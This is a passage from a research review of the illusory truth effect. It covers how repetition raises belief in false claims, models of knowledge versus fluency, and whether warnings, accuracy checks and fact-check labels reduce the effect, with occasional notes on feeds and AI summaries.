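Both gains are far smaller than the half-point or more that one exposure added in Hassan and Barber's experiments, even though participants here gave their ratings immediately. The claims' starting positions on the scale probably explain some of the difference. Hassan and Barber chose plausible statements with average ratings near the midpoint, whereas Bowes and Fazio chose false ones that most people already doubted. A single repetition could therefore noticeably move belief in an invented detail about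 an obscure subject, but it may have less effect on a rumour that most people find absurd.

### Sharing and behaviour

Repetition also makes people more willing to share a claim. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 260 people in all, in which participants chose which statements they would like to share on social media. They more often chose statements they had already seen. The researchers' analysis indicates that this happened because repeated statements seemed more accurate, although this kind of analysis cannot fully exclude a third factor, such as liking, that raised both perceived accuracy and sharing.

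If sharing works this way outside experiments, repetition leads to more repetition, because people share what they have seen and give others a first exposure, which has the largest effect. But these experiments measure choices made in a study, where sharing has no real consequences, such as damage to a person's reputation.

Evidence on other behaviour is much thinner. Hassan and Barber cite a 2020 study in which Bursztyn and colleagues compared two Fox News programmes. Early in the pandemic, Sean Hannity played down COVID-19 while Tucker Carlson warned about it. A one-standard-deviation increase in viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with 34% more COVID-19 deaths by one date in April 2020. The messages may well have changed what viewers did. But the hosts made different claims and gave different arguments, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repetition from that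 of persuasion.

### Beyond the tested range

The logarithmic formula has no upper limit, but the rating scale stops at 6. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, people gave new statements an average rating of 3.64. From there, the formula with b at 0.4 predicts an average of 6 after about 360 exposures. The data don't support that prediction, because the highest average recorded was 4.87, and ratings had nearly stopped rising by then.

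Hassan and Barber apply their result to Donald Trump's false claim, made 86 times, that construction of a wall on the Mexican border had already begun. They suggest that each repetition made the claim seem a little truer. Their formula predicts a further rise of 0.45 points between 27 and 86 exposures, but it overstated the rise between 9 and 27. Also, not every listener would have heard the claim all 86 times.

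Belief might even fall after enough repetitions. Hassan and Barber cite one meta-analysis in which liking for a repeated stimulus rose up to about 62 exposures and then declined, and another in which attitudes to advertisements peaked at about ten exposures. Judgments of truth may behave differently, and no experiment described here used enough repetitions to find out.

Readers who suspect persuasion can react against repetition sooner. Koch and Zerback put the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and see an attempt to persuade them, which pulled belief back down. People have little reason to suspect persuasion when rating trivia but more when reading advertising or campaign slogans, so the curve from trivia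 probably overstates how much repetition increases belief in those messages.

The largest gap is that none of these studies varied both the number of exposures and the delay before testing. Hassan and Barber varied the number of exposures but tested everyone after a week, and Fazio and colleagues tested everyone the day after the last text. The month-long experiment varied the delay but used a single exposure. These studies therefore don't show whether the gain from 15 or 27 exposures fades as quickly as the gain from one. If it lasts longer, frequent repetition matters more than the flat end of the curve suggests, because it would keep belief raised between encounters. Without that measurement, even a precise count of how often people meet the same AI-made falsehood would not establish the lasting effect.

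## Does knowing better protect people?

Direct tests by several teams since 2015 suggest that knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition less than psychologists had long assumed, but probably more than the first of those tests suggested. Psychologists had assumed that repetition only sways people on claims they cannot judge for themselves, so someone who knows some geography could read "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" any number of times without believing it. Most experimenters chose obscure trivia, so most of the results described so far could not have shown whether knowledge helps.

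### Claims that people know to be false

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues ran that first test in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). They asked people to rate how true repeated and new statements were, including some that contradicted common knowledge. They estimated what participants knew from norms for how many people know each fact, and from a quiz after the experiment. Even participants who showed that they knew a one-eyed giant is called a cyclops gave a higher rating to "The Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant in Greek mythology" if they had read it before. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, describe the same pattern among young adults for the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

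Fazio, Brashier and colleagues called this knowledge neglect, meaning that people have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. The quiz shows that people can give the right answer when asked, but not that they thought of it while reading the sentence about the Minotaur, a Greek monster that sounds plausible. They may have thought of the cyclops and relied on the feeling of ease anyway, or the cyclops may never have come to mind.

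### Two models of the same judgment

Psychologists have turned these two explanations into simple models of a person answering "true" or "false". Both models use three probabilities:

- K (knowledge) is the chance that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge and can answer correctly from it.
- F (fluency) is the chance that the person relies on the ease of reading the claim and answers "true". Repetition raises F.
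- G (guessing) is the chance that a person with nothing else to go on guesses "true".

The models differ in the order of the steps. If knowledge comes first, a person who retrieves the right answer uses it, and ease matters only when retrieval fails. For a false claim,

P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

If fluency comes first, a person who finds the claim easy to read answers "true" without consulting what they know. Knowledge matters only when the claim doesn't feel easy:

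P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

Suppose a person has an 80% chance of retrieving the right answer (K = 0.8) and answers "true" half the time when guessing (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises the chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.3. In the knowledge-first model, the chance of calling the false claim true rises by two percentage points, from 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.45) = 0.11 to 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.13. In the fluency-first model, it rises by eighteen points, from 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.19 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.37.

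The gap between the models depends on how well people know the subject. In this table, G stays at 0.5, F rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and K varies.

| Chance of retrieving the answer (K) | "True" answers, knowledge first | "True" answers, fluency first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% → 65% | 55% → 65% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% → 32.5% | 32.5% → 47.5% |
| 0.8 | 11% → 13% | 19% → 37% |
| 1 | 0% → 0% | 10% → 30% |

When people know nothing about a subject, the two models make the same predictions, so experiments with obscure trivia cannot distinguish between them. As knowledge increases, the effect of repetition shrinks in the knowledge-first model. In the fluency-first model it grows, because informed people would otherwise reject more false claims, so repetition can turn more correct answers into wrong ones. Researchers can test this strange prediction.

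True claims don't help us choose between the models. Knowledge and ease both lead to the answer "true" for these claims, so the order makes no difference. Both formulas reduce to 1 − (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G), which rises from 91% to 93% with repetition in the example. Discernment is this figure minus the figure for false claims. After repetition, it stays at 80 points in the knowledge-first model but falls from 72 points to 56 in the fluency-first model. So if fluency comes first, repeating true and false claims equally often makes informed people worse at telling them apart.

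### Which model fits?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues fitted models of this kind to their data in 2015, and the results favoured the one in which people rely on fluency before checking their knowledge. They concluded that people sometimes rely on how easily they process a claim even when they know enough to reject it. Later writers on misinformation often cite the study for the broader claim in its title, "Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth".

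The finding about the Minotaur doesn't rule out the knowledge-first model, which allows repetition to raise belief in a known falsehood when K is less than 1. People who can name the cyclops in a quiz will sometimes fail to think of it while reading. The models differ in how large an effect they predict. Under the knowledge-first model, repetition has little influence on a claim whose refutation comes readily to mind.

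One later finding fits the knowledge-first model better. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that repetition did not make entirely implausible statements, such as "The earth is a perfect square", seem more accurate. Nearly everyone knows that claim is false, yet the fluency-first model predicts that repeating it would make it seem much more accurate. Defenders of the model could reply that people don't rely on ease of processing when a claim is absurd. But then knowledge must determine when people rely on ease, which gives up most of what made the model distinctive.

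In *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) reanalysed raw ratings from 32 studies, converted to a scale from −1 to 1, to estimate how much people really differ in their response to repetition. The typical spread between people was 0.32 for trivia that almost nobody knows and 0.02 for trivia that most people can judge correctly. The small spread for known trivia more likely means that repetition had a small effect on everyone than that it moved everyone by the same large amount, because studies in which the spread was small relative to the random variation in each person's ratings also tended to have small average effects (the correlation was 0.76).

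This evidence doesn't settle the question, because both models treat a judgment as a yes-or-no answer reached in fixed steps, while real people may weigh knowledge and ease together or vary from one claim to the next. K also varies within a person. Someone will retrieve more when reading carefully at a desk than when scrolling on a bus, so even under the knowledge-first model, a distracted reader is more vulnerable than one would expect from a quiz score.

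### How absurd can a claim be?

Most false claims that circulate online are less obscure than trivia and less absurd than the claim that the planet is square. Pennycook and colleagues tested real fake-news headlines, shown as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made participants rate it as more accurate, both in the same session and a week later, even though they believed few of the headlines overall. The effect also appeared when headlines conflicted with a participant's politics. They concluded that extreme implausibility limits the effect, but that a claim needs only a little plausibility for repetition to make it more believable.

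Fazio and colleagues offered another explanation for the limit in their 2019 paper. They argue that repetition also increases belief in absurd claims, but that rating scales are too coarse to show the increase. Suppose a reader is 99.9% sure that the earth is not a square and becomes 99.5% sure after seeing the claim again. The reader chooses "definitely false" both times, so the experimenter records no change. Fazio and colleagues infer that enough repetition will make even highly implausible statements more plausible.

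In *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) repeated highly implausible statements five times instead of once and had people rate them on a 100-point scale, which can register small changes in belief. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones. The increase came from about half of the participants, while the rest showed no increase or a slight decrease.

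The two accounts of absurd claims differ less than they appear to. Pennycook and colleagues used one exposure and a coarse rating scale. A rise in belief too small for that design to detect would matter little to any one reader, but it could matter across a large audience. If the average odds ratio in the Truth Effect Database, 1.79, applied to a claim that only 1% of people accept, one exposure would raise that share to nearly 1.8%, or about 78,000 more "true" answers among ten million readers. However, the database mostly contains statements of middling plausibility, so the ratio may be smaller for claims that nearly everyone rejects.

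### Claims that contradict a person's beliefs

Readers may reject a claim because it conflicts with a position they hold, even if they don't know the specific facts. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that this should be a strong defence, because people read arguments against their own side more slowly, think of more objections to them and judge them less accurate. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction against the fluency account in two experiments with Americans who accept climate science.

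Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to climate science, so their own position was fresh in their minds. They then read a set of claims for eight seconds each. Some were claims a climate scientist would make, some a climate sceptic would make, and the rest were about the weather. After fifteen minutes of other tasks, they rated old and new claims from 1 to 6. The table shows the average ratings for participants who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

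| Experiment | Type of claim | New | Repeated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Aligned with scientists | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 |
| First | Aligned with sceptics | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Second | Aligned with scientists | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 |
| Second | Aligned with sceptics | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 |

People's views affected their ratings, since they rated the scientists' claims higher throughout. But one earlier exposure raised the ratings of the sceptics' claims by about half a point, and in the second experiment it raised the average above the midpoint of 3.5. The gain remained when Jiang and colleagues looked only at claims that participants had classed as sceptical, whose ratings rose from an estimated 2.46 to 3.14. It also appeared among the 36 people in the "Alarmed" group, the most concerned category in a standard survey on climate attitudes. Their average rating for sceptical claims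 rose from 2.97 to 3.50.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that repetition raises belief in agreeable and disagreeable claims to a similar extent is a little stronger than their data allow. In both experiments, the gain was about a quarter of a point larger for claims that fitted participants' views. The difference was not statistically significant, but samples this small could easily have missed a real one. They kept only 52 of 99 responses in the first experiment and 120 of 197 in the second, mainly because people had looked up the answers or failed a check for bots. In the second experiment, each person rated only four sceptical claims, two of them repeated.

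The study tested whether a firm attitude protects people, not whether knowledge does. A person can be alarmed about climate change and have no idea whether a particular statement about sea ice or past temperatures is correct. In the first experiment, half of the sceptics' claims were true. These participants had a firm attitude but often a low K, so both models predict that repetition would work on them. The experiments show that being on the right side of an issue does little to protect people who don't know the particular fact.

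Jiang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of claim together. They suggest that people might argue back more against a block of hostile claims, or against claims that threaten their identity. Very few participants were sceptics, so the experiments cannot show how sceptics respond to repeated scientific claims.

### Do careful thinkers resist?

Measures of intelligence and thinking style mostly fail to predict who is more swayed by repetition, although they should if some people check claims against what they know while others go by feel. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe a series of large studies in which cognitive ability, a preference for deliberation over intuition, and the need for quick, definite answers all failed to predict the size of the effect. Stump and colleagues did find that the last two predicted it ten minutes after exposure, but less so a week later. Two early studies found no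 link with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, and a later team found one in its first experiment but not its second. Professional fact-checkers are also susceptible to repetition.

Bowes and Fazio, who found that repetition slightly raised truth ratings for both conspiracy theories and matched trivia, also measured two traits. They used a fifteen-item questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to believe in conspiracies, and eight problems with tempting wrong answers to measure cognitive reflection. Neither trait changed the effect of repetition, but both were related to how true people found the statements in the first place. In the statistical model, a person one standard deviation higher in conspiracy belief rated the conspiracy theories nearly a full point higher on the six-point scale, whereas one repetition added 0.08 points. People who scored high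 on the reflection test gave somewhat lower ratings to the statements, all of which were false.

These null results may say more about the measurements than about people. To learn whether careful thinkers resist repetition, a researcher has to measure each participant's own gain accurately, and a gain calculated from a handful of ratings is mostly noise. Zajdler and Schnuerch quantify this with a signal-to-noise ratio, γ, which is the spread of real differences between people divided by the random variation in a single person's ratings. If each participant rates L repeated and L new statements, the reliability of the measured gains is

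ρ = γ² / (γ² + 2/L).

A reliability (ρ) of 1 would mean the measured differences between people were entirely real, and 0 would mean they were entirely noise. Across the reanalysed studies, γ ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. At that median, with 20 statements of each kind, ρ is 0.63.

Low reliability shrinks correlations. Even if the other trait is measured perfectly, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of ρ. A true correlation of 0.30 between, say, reflection and resistance would appear as 0.24 in this typical study. If γ were only 0.1, ρ would be 0.09 and the same correlation would appear as 0.09, which most researchers would report as no relationship. Recruiting more people doesn't correct this, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the shrunken figure. Using more statements per person does, but reaching a reliability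 of 0.8 takes about 48 of each kind at a γ of 0.41 and 800 of each kind at a γ of 0.1.

The choice of statements also affects whether a study can detect differences between people. One experiment by Pennycook and colleagues combined unknown trivia with a few well-known truths and falsehoods. When Zajdler and Schnuerch analysed all the statements together, people barely differed in their response to repetition (a spread of 0.02), but the spread rose to 0.16 when they kept only the unknown trivia. Bowes and Fazio used false statements that most people already doubted, and repetition changed the ratings very little, so their design was unlikely to detect a trait that changes the effect.

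This criticism makes the null results less informative, but it doesn't show that careful thinkers are protected. A weak measurement can produce a null result whether or not a relationship exists. Zajdler and Schnuerch also inferred the problem from similar experiments, because they could not obtain the data from the studies that looked for these relationships. The differences between people also seem short-lived. In the month-long experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the spread between people fell from 0.29 immediately after exposure to 0.02 a month later, as the effect itself faded. A trait that predicts who is swayed right after exposure may therefore predict very little about who is still swayed a month later.

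### Age

Older people have had longer to accumulate knowledge, which protects them from some repeated falsehoods. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite a 2017 study by Brashier and colleagues in which repetition had a smaller effect on older adults than on younger ones when the falsehoods contradicted something they knew. When the falsehoods concerned things they didn't know, the two groups did not differ. The knowledge-first model predicts this pattern if older adults retrieve more of what they know.

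News headlines give the opposite result. Lyons (2023) analysed three large surveys, each representative of the United States, in which people rated real political headlines twice, about two weeks apart, and half of the headlines in the second round were repeats. The effect of earlier exposure increased with age and was strongest among people over 60, and the difference seemed largest for false headlines. The two findings are compatible because headlines usually report new events, which a lifetime of general knowledge seldom covers. Lyons stresses that the differences between age groups were quite small, so the results give no reason to think repetition mainly affects older people. Children show the effect as well.

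### Which claims and people are most exposed

Repetition increases belief most for plausible claims on subjects where the reader doesn't already know the answer. Readers are unlikely to believe a false statement about the capital of France, but they could easily come to believe an invented side effect of an unfamiliar medicine, a made-up court ruling or a wrong date for a minor historical event. Fluent, specific and slightly dull errors like these are probably a greater risk than spectacular lies, although the evidence comes from trivia and headlines written by people, not from AI-generated text.

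Susceptibility therefore depends more on the subject than on the type of person. A pharmacist who would immediately spot a false drug interaction is as susceptible as anyone else to a repeated falsehood about zoning law. Researchers have not yet found a group made safe by traits such as intelligence or a tendency to reflect, and a strong opinion on an issue offers little protection against an unfamiliar claim about it. Protection seems to depend on whether the reader knows the specific fact and thinks of it in time.

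Readers have trouble noticing when a claim is outside their own knowledge. Repeating a falsehood can make them think they already knew it, an illusion of prior knowledge that Speckmann and Unkelbach reported in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024).

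## Do warnings and accuracy checks work?

Readers who can't tell which claims lie outside their knowledge could still protect themselves by reading everything more carefully. Psychologists have tried to encourage this with a general warning that some claims may be false, and with an accuracy check, which asks people to judge whether each claim is true when they first see it. Neither method requires anyone to know in advance which claims are false, so both could be used on feeds and chatbots that produce far more text than fact-checkers can read. In experiments, both reduce the effect of repetition if they come before or during the first reading. These experiments used trivia, headlines and product claims, and did not specifically test AI-generated text.

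### Warnings before the first reading

Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, had people read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each. Half of the claims were true, and all were hard to judge, for example "The mouth of a sea urchin is on its top" (false). In the first experiment, the researchers warned about half of the 220 students beforehand that half of the claims were false, but not the rest. Three to six days later, all the students judged the old claims and 36 new ones on a six-point scale. Two more experiments, with 282 and 404 online workers, used a delay of twenty minutes and varied when the warning appeared.

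The table shows how many claims people placed on the "true" side of the scale.

| Experiment | Warning | New claims | Repeated claims | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 51% | 70% | 1.31 |
| First | Before exposure | 51% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Second | None | 48% | 78% | 1.70 |
| Second | Before test only | 46% | 80% | 1.85 |
| Second | Before exposure and test | 53% | 65% | 0.72 |
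| Third | Before test only | 49% | 76% | 1.47 |
| Third | Before exposure and test | 50% | 61% | 0.64 |

A warning before the first reading cut the effect by about half, but a warning given only before the test did not reduce it. It made no difference whether the researchers said that "half" or "some" of the claims were false.

The warning lowered ratings of repeated claims but not new ones, so it didn't simply make people stricter overall. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, found the same pattern online with a warning that half of the statements were false. They also placed obscure statements among others that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. People rated the obscure statements as less credible when the others were blatantly false, whether the obscure statements were repeated or new, and with or without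 a warning. Blatantly false statements seem to make people doubt the claims around them, whereas a warning specifically weakens the effect of having read a claim before.

### Warnings and true claims

Jalbert and colleagues found that a warning reduced the effect of repetition equally for true and false claims, and did not consistently improve people's ability to tell them apart. In one condition of the third experiment, that ability fell slightly for repeated claims.

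Whether a blanket warning is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of what people read is true. Suppose someone sees 100 hard-to-judge claims in a feed, 90 of them true, and then sees them all again a few days later. Based on the first experiment, this person would accept about 70 without a warning and 60 with one. The warning would prevent about one false belief and nine true ones. If half of the claims were false, it would prevent about five of each.

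### Why pooled studies show little benefit

Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings in their meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people before exposure and 0.44 in studies that did not, but the difference was not significant after controlling for other study features. For warnings before the test, the averages were 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without. The test-phase result agrees with the experiments, but the exposure-phase result needs explaining.

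Poor reporting is probably part of the explanation. Many papers, especially older ones, don't state what researchers told participants before they read the claims. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that assuming these studies gave no warning could misclassify them. The published analysis therefore treats the warning before exposure as unknown for 162 of the 366 results and estimates the missing values statistically. Only 41 results certainly had no warning, so their average is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.57).

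An accuracy check can also act as a warning, because asking people whether a claim is true implies that it might be false. Ye and colleagues did not count such requests as warnings, so some participants in their "no warning" group may already have been on their guard. Their "warning" group also includes studies that attached cues to particular claims. Some of those cues marked claims as true, which if anything strengthens the effect of repetition. Both choices would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

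The experiments are better evidence about what a warning does, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the warning and changed little else. However, the pooled results count against a broader conclusion by Jalbert and colleagues, who argue that most laboratory studies alert people to falsehoods, and that without such alerts the effect is two to three times as large as the usual estimates. If that held generally, studies without a warning should average far more than 0.44, even after a correction for publication bias. Jalbert and colleagues probably found large effects partly because they chose claims that were especially hard to judge.

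### Judging truth at the first encounter

The pooled evidence for accuracy checks is much stronger. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.10 when people judged each claim's truth the first time they encountered it, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they just read or listened. The interval around 0.10 runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the remaining effect could be zero. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the studies.

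Brashier and colleagues studied what they call behaving like a fact-checker, which means searching one's own memory, not looking things up. In four experiments, people first rated statements for either interest or truth, and later rated the truth of those statements and new ones. The last two experiments, with 68 and 89 students, ended with a quiz that showed which falsehoods each person knew enough to reject. The table gives the average truth ratings of falsehoods on a six-point scale.

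| Delay | First task | Known falsehoods, new → repeated | Unknown falsehoods, new → repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rate interest | 2.66 → 2.95 | 3.93 → 4.07 |
| None | Rate truth | 2.44 → 2.32 | 3.87 → 4.02 |
| Two days | Rate interest | 2.67 → 2.87 | 3.96 → 4.10 |
| Two days | Rate truth | 2.61 → 2.52 | 3.91 → 4.08 |

When people first rated how interesting claims were, repetition made falsehoods seem truer, even those they knew were false. Rating the claims' truth first removed this effect for falsehoods people knew were false, but when they didn't know, repetition raised truth ratings by about 0.15 points whichever task they had done.

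The results after the two tasks fit different models of how people combine knowledge with ease of reading. After the interest task, repetition raised belief in known falsehoods at least as much as in unknown ones, as the fluency-first model predicts. After the truth task, repetition had no effect on known falsehoods, which fits the knowledge-first model better. Perhaps people use their knowledge first only when something prompts them to look for it, which would help explain why earlier tests of the two models disagreed. This explanation is tentative because the samples were small.

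An accuracy check also works for headlines and outside Western countries. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested COVID-19 headlines on 997 people in India, 1,184 in the Philippines and two groups of professional content moderators, mostly from those countries. The first group of 199 moderators began by rating how interesting the headlines were. Having seen a headline once before raised the share they considered accurate from 45.3% to 48.5%, so their job evidently did not lead them to judge accuracy by default. In the later experiments, asking people at first exposure whether a headline was accurate removed the effect of repetition on false headlines, both among the general public and among 239 other moderators.

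### Does a check work without knowledge?

Brashier and colleagues concluded that an accuracy check helps only people who have relevant knowledge, but a later experiment suggests otherwise. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed people claims about products from invented brands such as Yabu and Pulki, so nobody could have known whether the claims were true. The 527 people who only read the claims later rated repeated ones as truer than new ones. The 519 who judged each claim's truth as they read it gave repeated and new claims similar ratings.

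Bell and colleagues suggest that people store their verdict along with the claim and sometimes remember it later. In support of this, when people had judged whether claims were true, they rated those labelled as advertising lower at first and still slightly lower in the test phase. The verdict doesn't have to rest on knowledge, because people can remember a guess too.

This explanation doesn't account for the unknown falsehoods in the experiments by Brashier and colleagues, where people also judged whether statements were true but repetition still had its usual effect. One difference is that Brashier and colleagues warned everyone that some statements were false, including those who rated interest. The warning may have already partly protected the comparison group, so the accuracy check had less effect. The pooled average of 0.10, which comes mostly from obscure trivia, suggests that a check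 does reduce the effect of repetition for claims people know nothing about. The benefit is probably more reliable when people know the correct answer.

Phrasing a claim as a question may also help, even when readers aren't asked to rate its accuracy. Mattavelli and colleagues found in three experiments that presenting largely unknown claims as questions reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it. A question leaves open whether the claim is true, so readers have less reason to assume it is.

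### How long does the protection last?

This protection may last longer than the limit of about two days that Ye and colleagues give. Brashier and colleagues found that the check still protected people after two days, but they did not test a longer delay. Nadarevic and Erdfelder saw the effect return after a week, so the protection could end at any point between two days and a week.

The benefit of an accuracy check may also last longer for some claims than for others. Nadarevic and Erdfelder used ambiguous statements, so participants who checked one could later rely only on remembering their verdict, and memory for such details is weak. Someone who rejects a false claim because they know the right answer will still know it a week later, although they may not think of it. None of these experiments tested known falsehoods after a week, so this difference is a guess.

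Warnings reduced the effect for at least as long. In the first experiment by Jalbert and colleagues, the effect three to six days after a single warning was about half as large as without one. The effect of one exposure also fades on its own, so losing that protection matters most in the first weeks or when the claim is repeated.

### Why the first reading matters

Both measures work at the first reading because that is when people decide how to take a claim. Jalbert and colleagues argue that a warning suspends the usual assumption that others are telling the truth, so readers think of ways the claim could be wrong. For example, a reader who has been warned may respond to the claim that biking is the first event in a triathlon by wondering whether swimming comes first. On seeing the claim again, the reader also remembers that alternative and is less certain the claim is true.

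A warning given just before the test comes too late, because readers have already taken the claim in as probably true. It also adds little, since the question "Is this true?" already suggests that the claim might be false. Jalbert and colleagues also considered whether people warned before reading just remember that the claims came from an unreliable list. That memory should fade, so the warning should have worked better after twenty minutes than after several days, but its benefit was about the same.

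Late warnings can work if they do more than mention falsehoods. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, reduced the effect of repetition by explaining it to people and asking them to prevent it. This instruction is demanding because people must recognise when familiarity is influencing them.

Paying more attention is not enough on its own. In the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues, people who rated truth took 5.6 seconds per statement, compared with 4.1 for those who rated interest. The extra time alone doesn't explain why rating truth protected them, because they weren't protected from claims they didn't know were false. Ye and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of repetition when people saw each statement for more than five seconds at first exposure, although this result depended on how they filled in missing data. A reader who studies a false claim closely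 without asking whether it is true could end up more inclined to believe it.

### Feeds and AI summaries

People scrolling a feed or skimming an AI summary most resemble the participants who only read or did an unrelated task, the two groups in which repetition had the largest effects. People also don't seem to become more careful when a source is obviously mixed. Bell and colleagues varied the share of claims labelled as advertising from 20% to 60%, and the effect of repetition did not change. In an earlier study with a similar design, people noticed the mix and used it to guess where a claim had come from, but they apparently don't use it to judge truth.

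Platforms and AI companies would therefore have to supply the prompt. Jalbert and colleagues suggest putting reminders at the top of social media feeds and of articles that have not been fact-checked. Such reminders would be easy to add, but participants in their study saw the warning immediately before three minutes of reading. A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is also a general warning, and people who see it every day may stop noticing it. The experiments on warnings did not test whether this happens.

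Accuracy checks are harder to build into ordinary reading. In the experiments, people rated every claim because the researchers told them to. Lin and colleagues recommend occasionally asking moderators to judge accuracy, but their participants rated all the headlines in the exposure phase. It is unclear whether rating one claim in twenty would make people judge the other nineteen more carefully. Rating every claim in a feed would be tiresome, even if each check were brief, and a person who asks a chatbot one question has little reason to check the other claims in the answer.

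Brashier and colleagues suggest saving careful checks for high-stakes judgments, such as large purchases or votes. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the checks can come too late. A person choosing a medicine may check what they read that day, after several passing mentions of an invented side effect have already made it familiar. When they first saw the claim, they had no reason to think it would matter.

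## Does it help to know that the source is unreliable?

A general warning leaves readers to work out which claims are false. Someone who has already checked a claim, or knows that its source is careless, can instead attach that information to the claim itself. Psychologists call this a veracity cue. It may be a fact-checker's tag, doubtful phrasing such as "it is unlikely that", the name of an unreliable source, or later feedback that the claim was false. A label saying only that AI generated the claim doesn't count, because it gives no information about whether the claim is true.

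Cues about whether a claim is true usually lower belief in false claims, and some lower it enough to cancel the effect of repetition. They work less well when people forget them or when their wording is uncertain. The experiments used trivia, news headlines and marketing claims, and none was designed to test AI-generated text.

### Cues across studies

Ye and colleagues grouped experiments by the cue people received when they first saw a claim. Without a cue, the average effect of repetition was 0.43 (287 results). With a cue that the claim was false, it was −0.18 (40 results, 95% confidence interval −0.33 to −0.03), so people rated these claims as slightly less true than new claims. With a cue that the claim was true, the average was 0.70 (33 results), but the increase over no cue was significant only under some assumptions about missing data.

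An average just below zero means that people rated claims marked "false" only slightly below new ones. People had no particular reason to doubt the new claims in these experiments, so anyone who remembered and accepted the cue would have rated the marked claims much lower. Many people probably forgot the cue or gave it little weight.

The results also differ a great deal by type of cue.

| "False" cue at first exposure | Number of results | Published figure (95% interval) | Likely effect of repetition |
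|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 5 | 0.04 (−0.29 to 0.38) | 0.47 |
| Doubtful phrasing | 7 | −0.57 (−0.87 to −0.29) | −0.14 |
| Unreliable source | 16 | −0.73 (−0.95 to −0.50) | −0.30 |
| Immediate feedback | 2 | −0.91 (−1.44 to −0.39) | −0.48 |
| Delayed feedback | 7 | −1.12 (−1.51 to −0.73) | −0.69 |

Ye and colleagues present the published figures as effect sizes, but they are probably changes from the no-cue average of 0.43. If they were effect sizes, their average, weighted by the number of results, would be −0.68, which is hard to reconcile with the −0.18 for all "false" cues together. Adding 0.43 to each figure gives the last column, where the weighted average is −0.25. The paper's wording also fits this reading, since it describes a "significant decrease" for most cues and "no reliable effect" for labels.

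The distinction matters most for labels. Because 0.04 is a change in the effect of repetition, the effect is about as large with a label as without one. If 0.04 were the size of the effect itself, a label would almost eliminate it.

Five results are too few to establish that labels don't work. The interval is consistent with labels removing two-thirds of the effect of repetition or nearly doubling it. The figures for feedback and doubtful phrasing are also uncertain. The meta-analysis contains about two results per study, so seven results may come from only three or four studies. Delayed feedback reduced the effect significantly more than doubtful phrasing did, but the interval for the difference almost reaches zero (−1.04 to −0.06), and there are ten such comparisons among the five types of cue. The sixteen results for unreliable sources are firmer evidence that a discredited source reduces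 the effect in a typical experiment, but the results as a whole are not enough to rank the cues.

Typical experiments may also overstate how well cues work. In three-quarters of all the results in the meta-analysis, people judged the claims on the day they first saw them. If the experiments with cues followed the same pattern, most participants had little time to forget the cues.

### "Disputed" tags and "false" labels

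Facebook's first major measure against fake news was a caution symbol with the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Pennycook and colleagues tested this warning in two experiments in early 2017. In one, 949 online workers saw six real and six fabricated headlines laid out as Facebook posts, and said whether they would share each one. Half the participants saw the warning on every fabricated headline. About a minute later, everyone rated the accuracy of those twelve headlines and twelve new ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

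People noticed the tags, since they were willing to share 24% of the fabricated headlines with tags and 35% of those without. But repetition had nearly the same effect on fabricated headlines in both groups (d = 0.23 with tags and 0.26 without). It raised their average rating from about 1.6 to 1.7 in the group with tags and from about 1.7 to 1.8 in the group without. A repeated fabricated headline with a tag was therefore rated about the same as a new one without a tag, so the tag offset only about one earlier exposure.

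The group that saw tags also seemed to give slightly lower ratings to new, untagged fabricated headlines. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that the tags made people more distrustful in general instead of teaching them which stories were false. Ratings of real headlines did not change.

The tags did better in the other experiment, which had 940 participants. For headlines that participants had not seen before the study, the effect of repetition was 0.14 with tags and 0.25 without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers included headlines that people already knew, the effect was 0.06 with tags and 0.24 without, a significant difference. They suggest that people who already knew a story may have found it easier to remember the tag. Among the 566 participants who returned a week later, each earlier exposure had raised ratings of fabricated headlines by 0.036 points with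 tags and 0.061 points without, but this difference was not significant.

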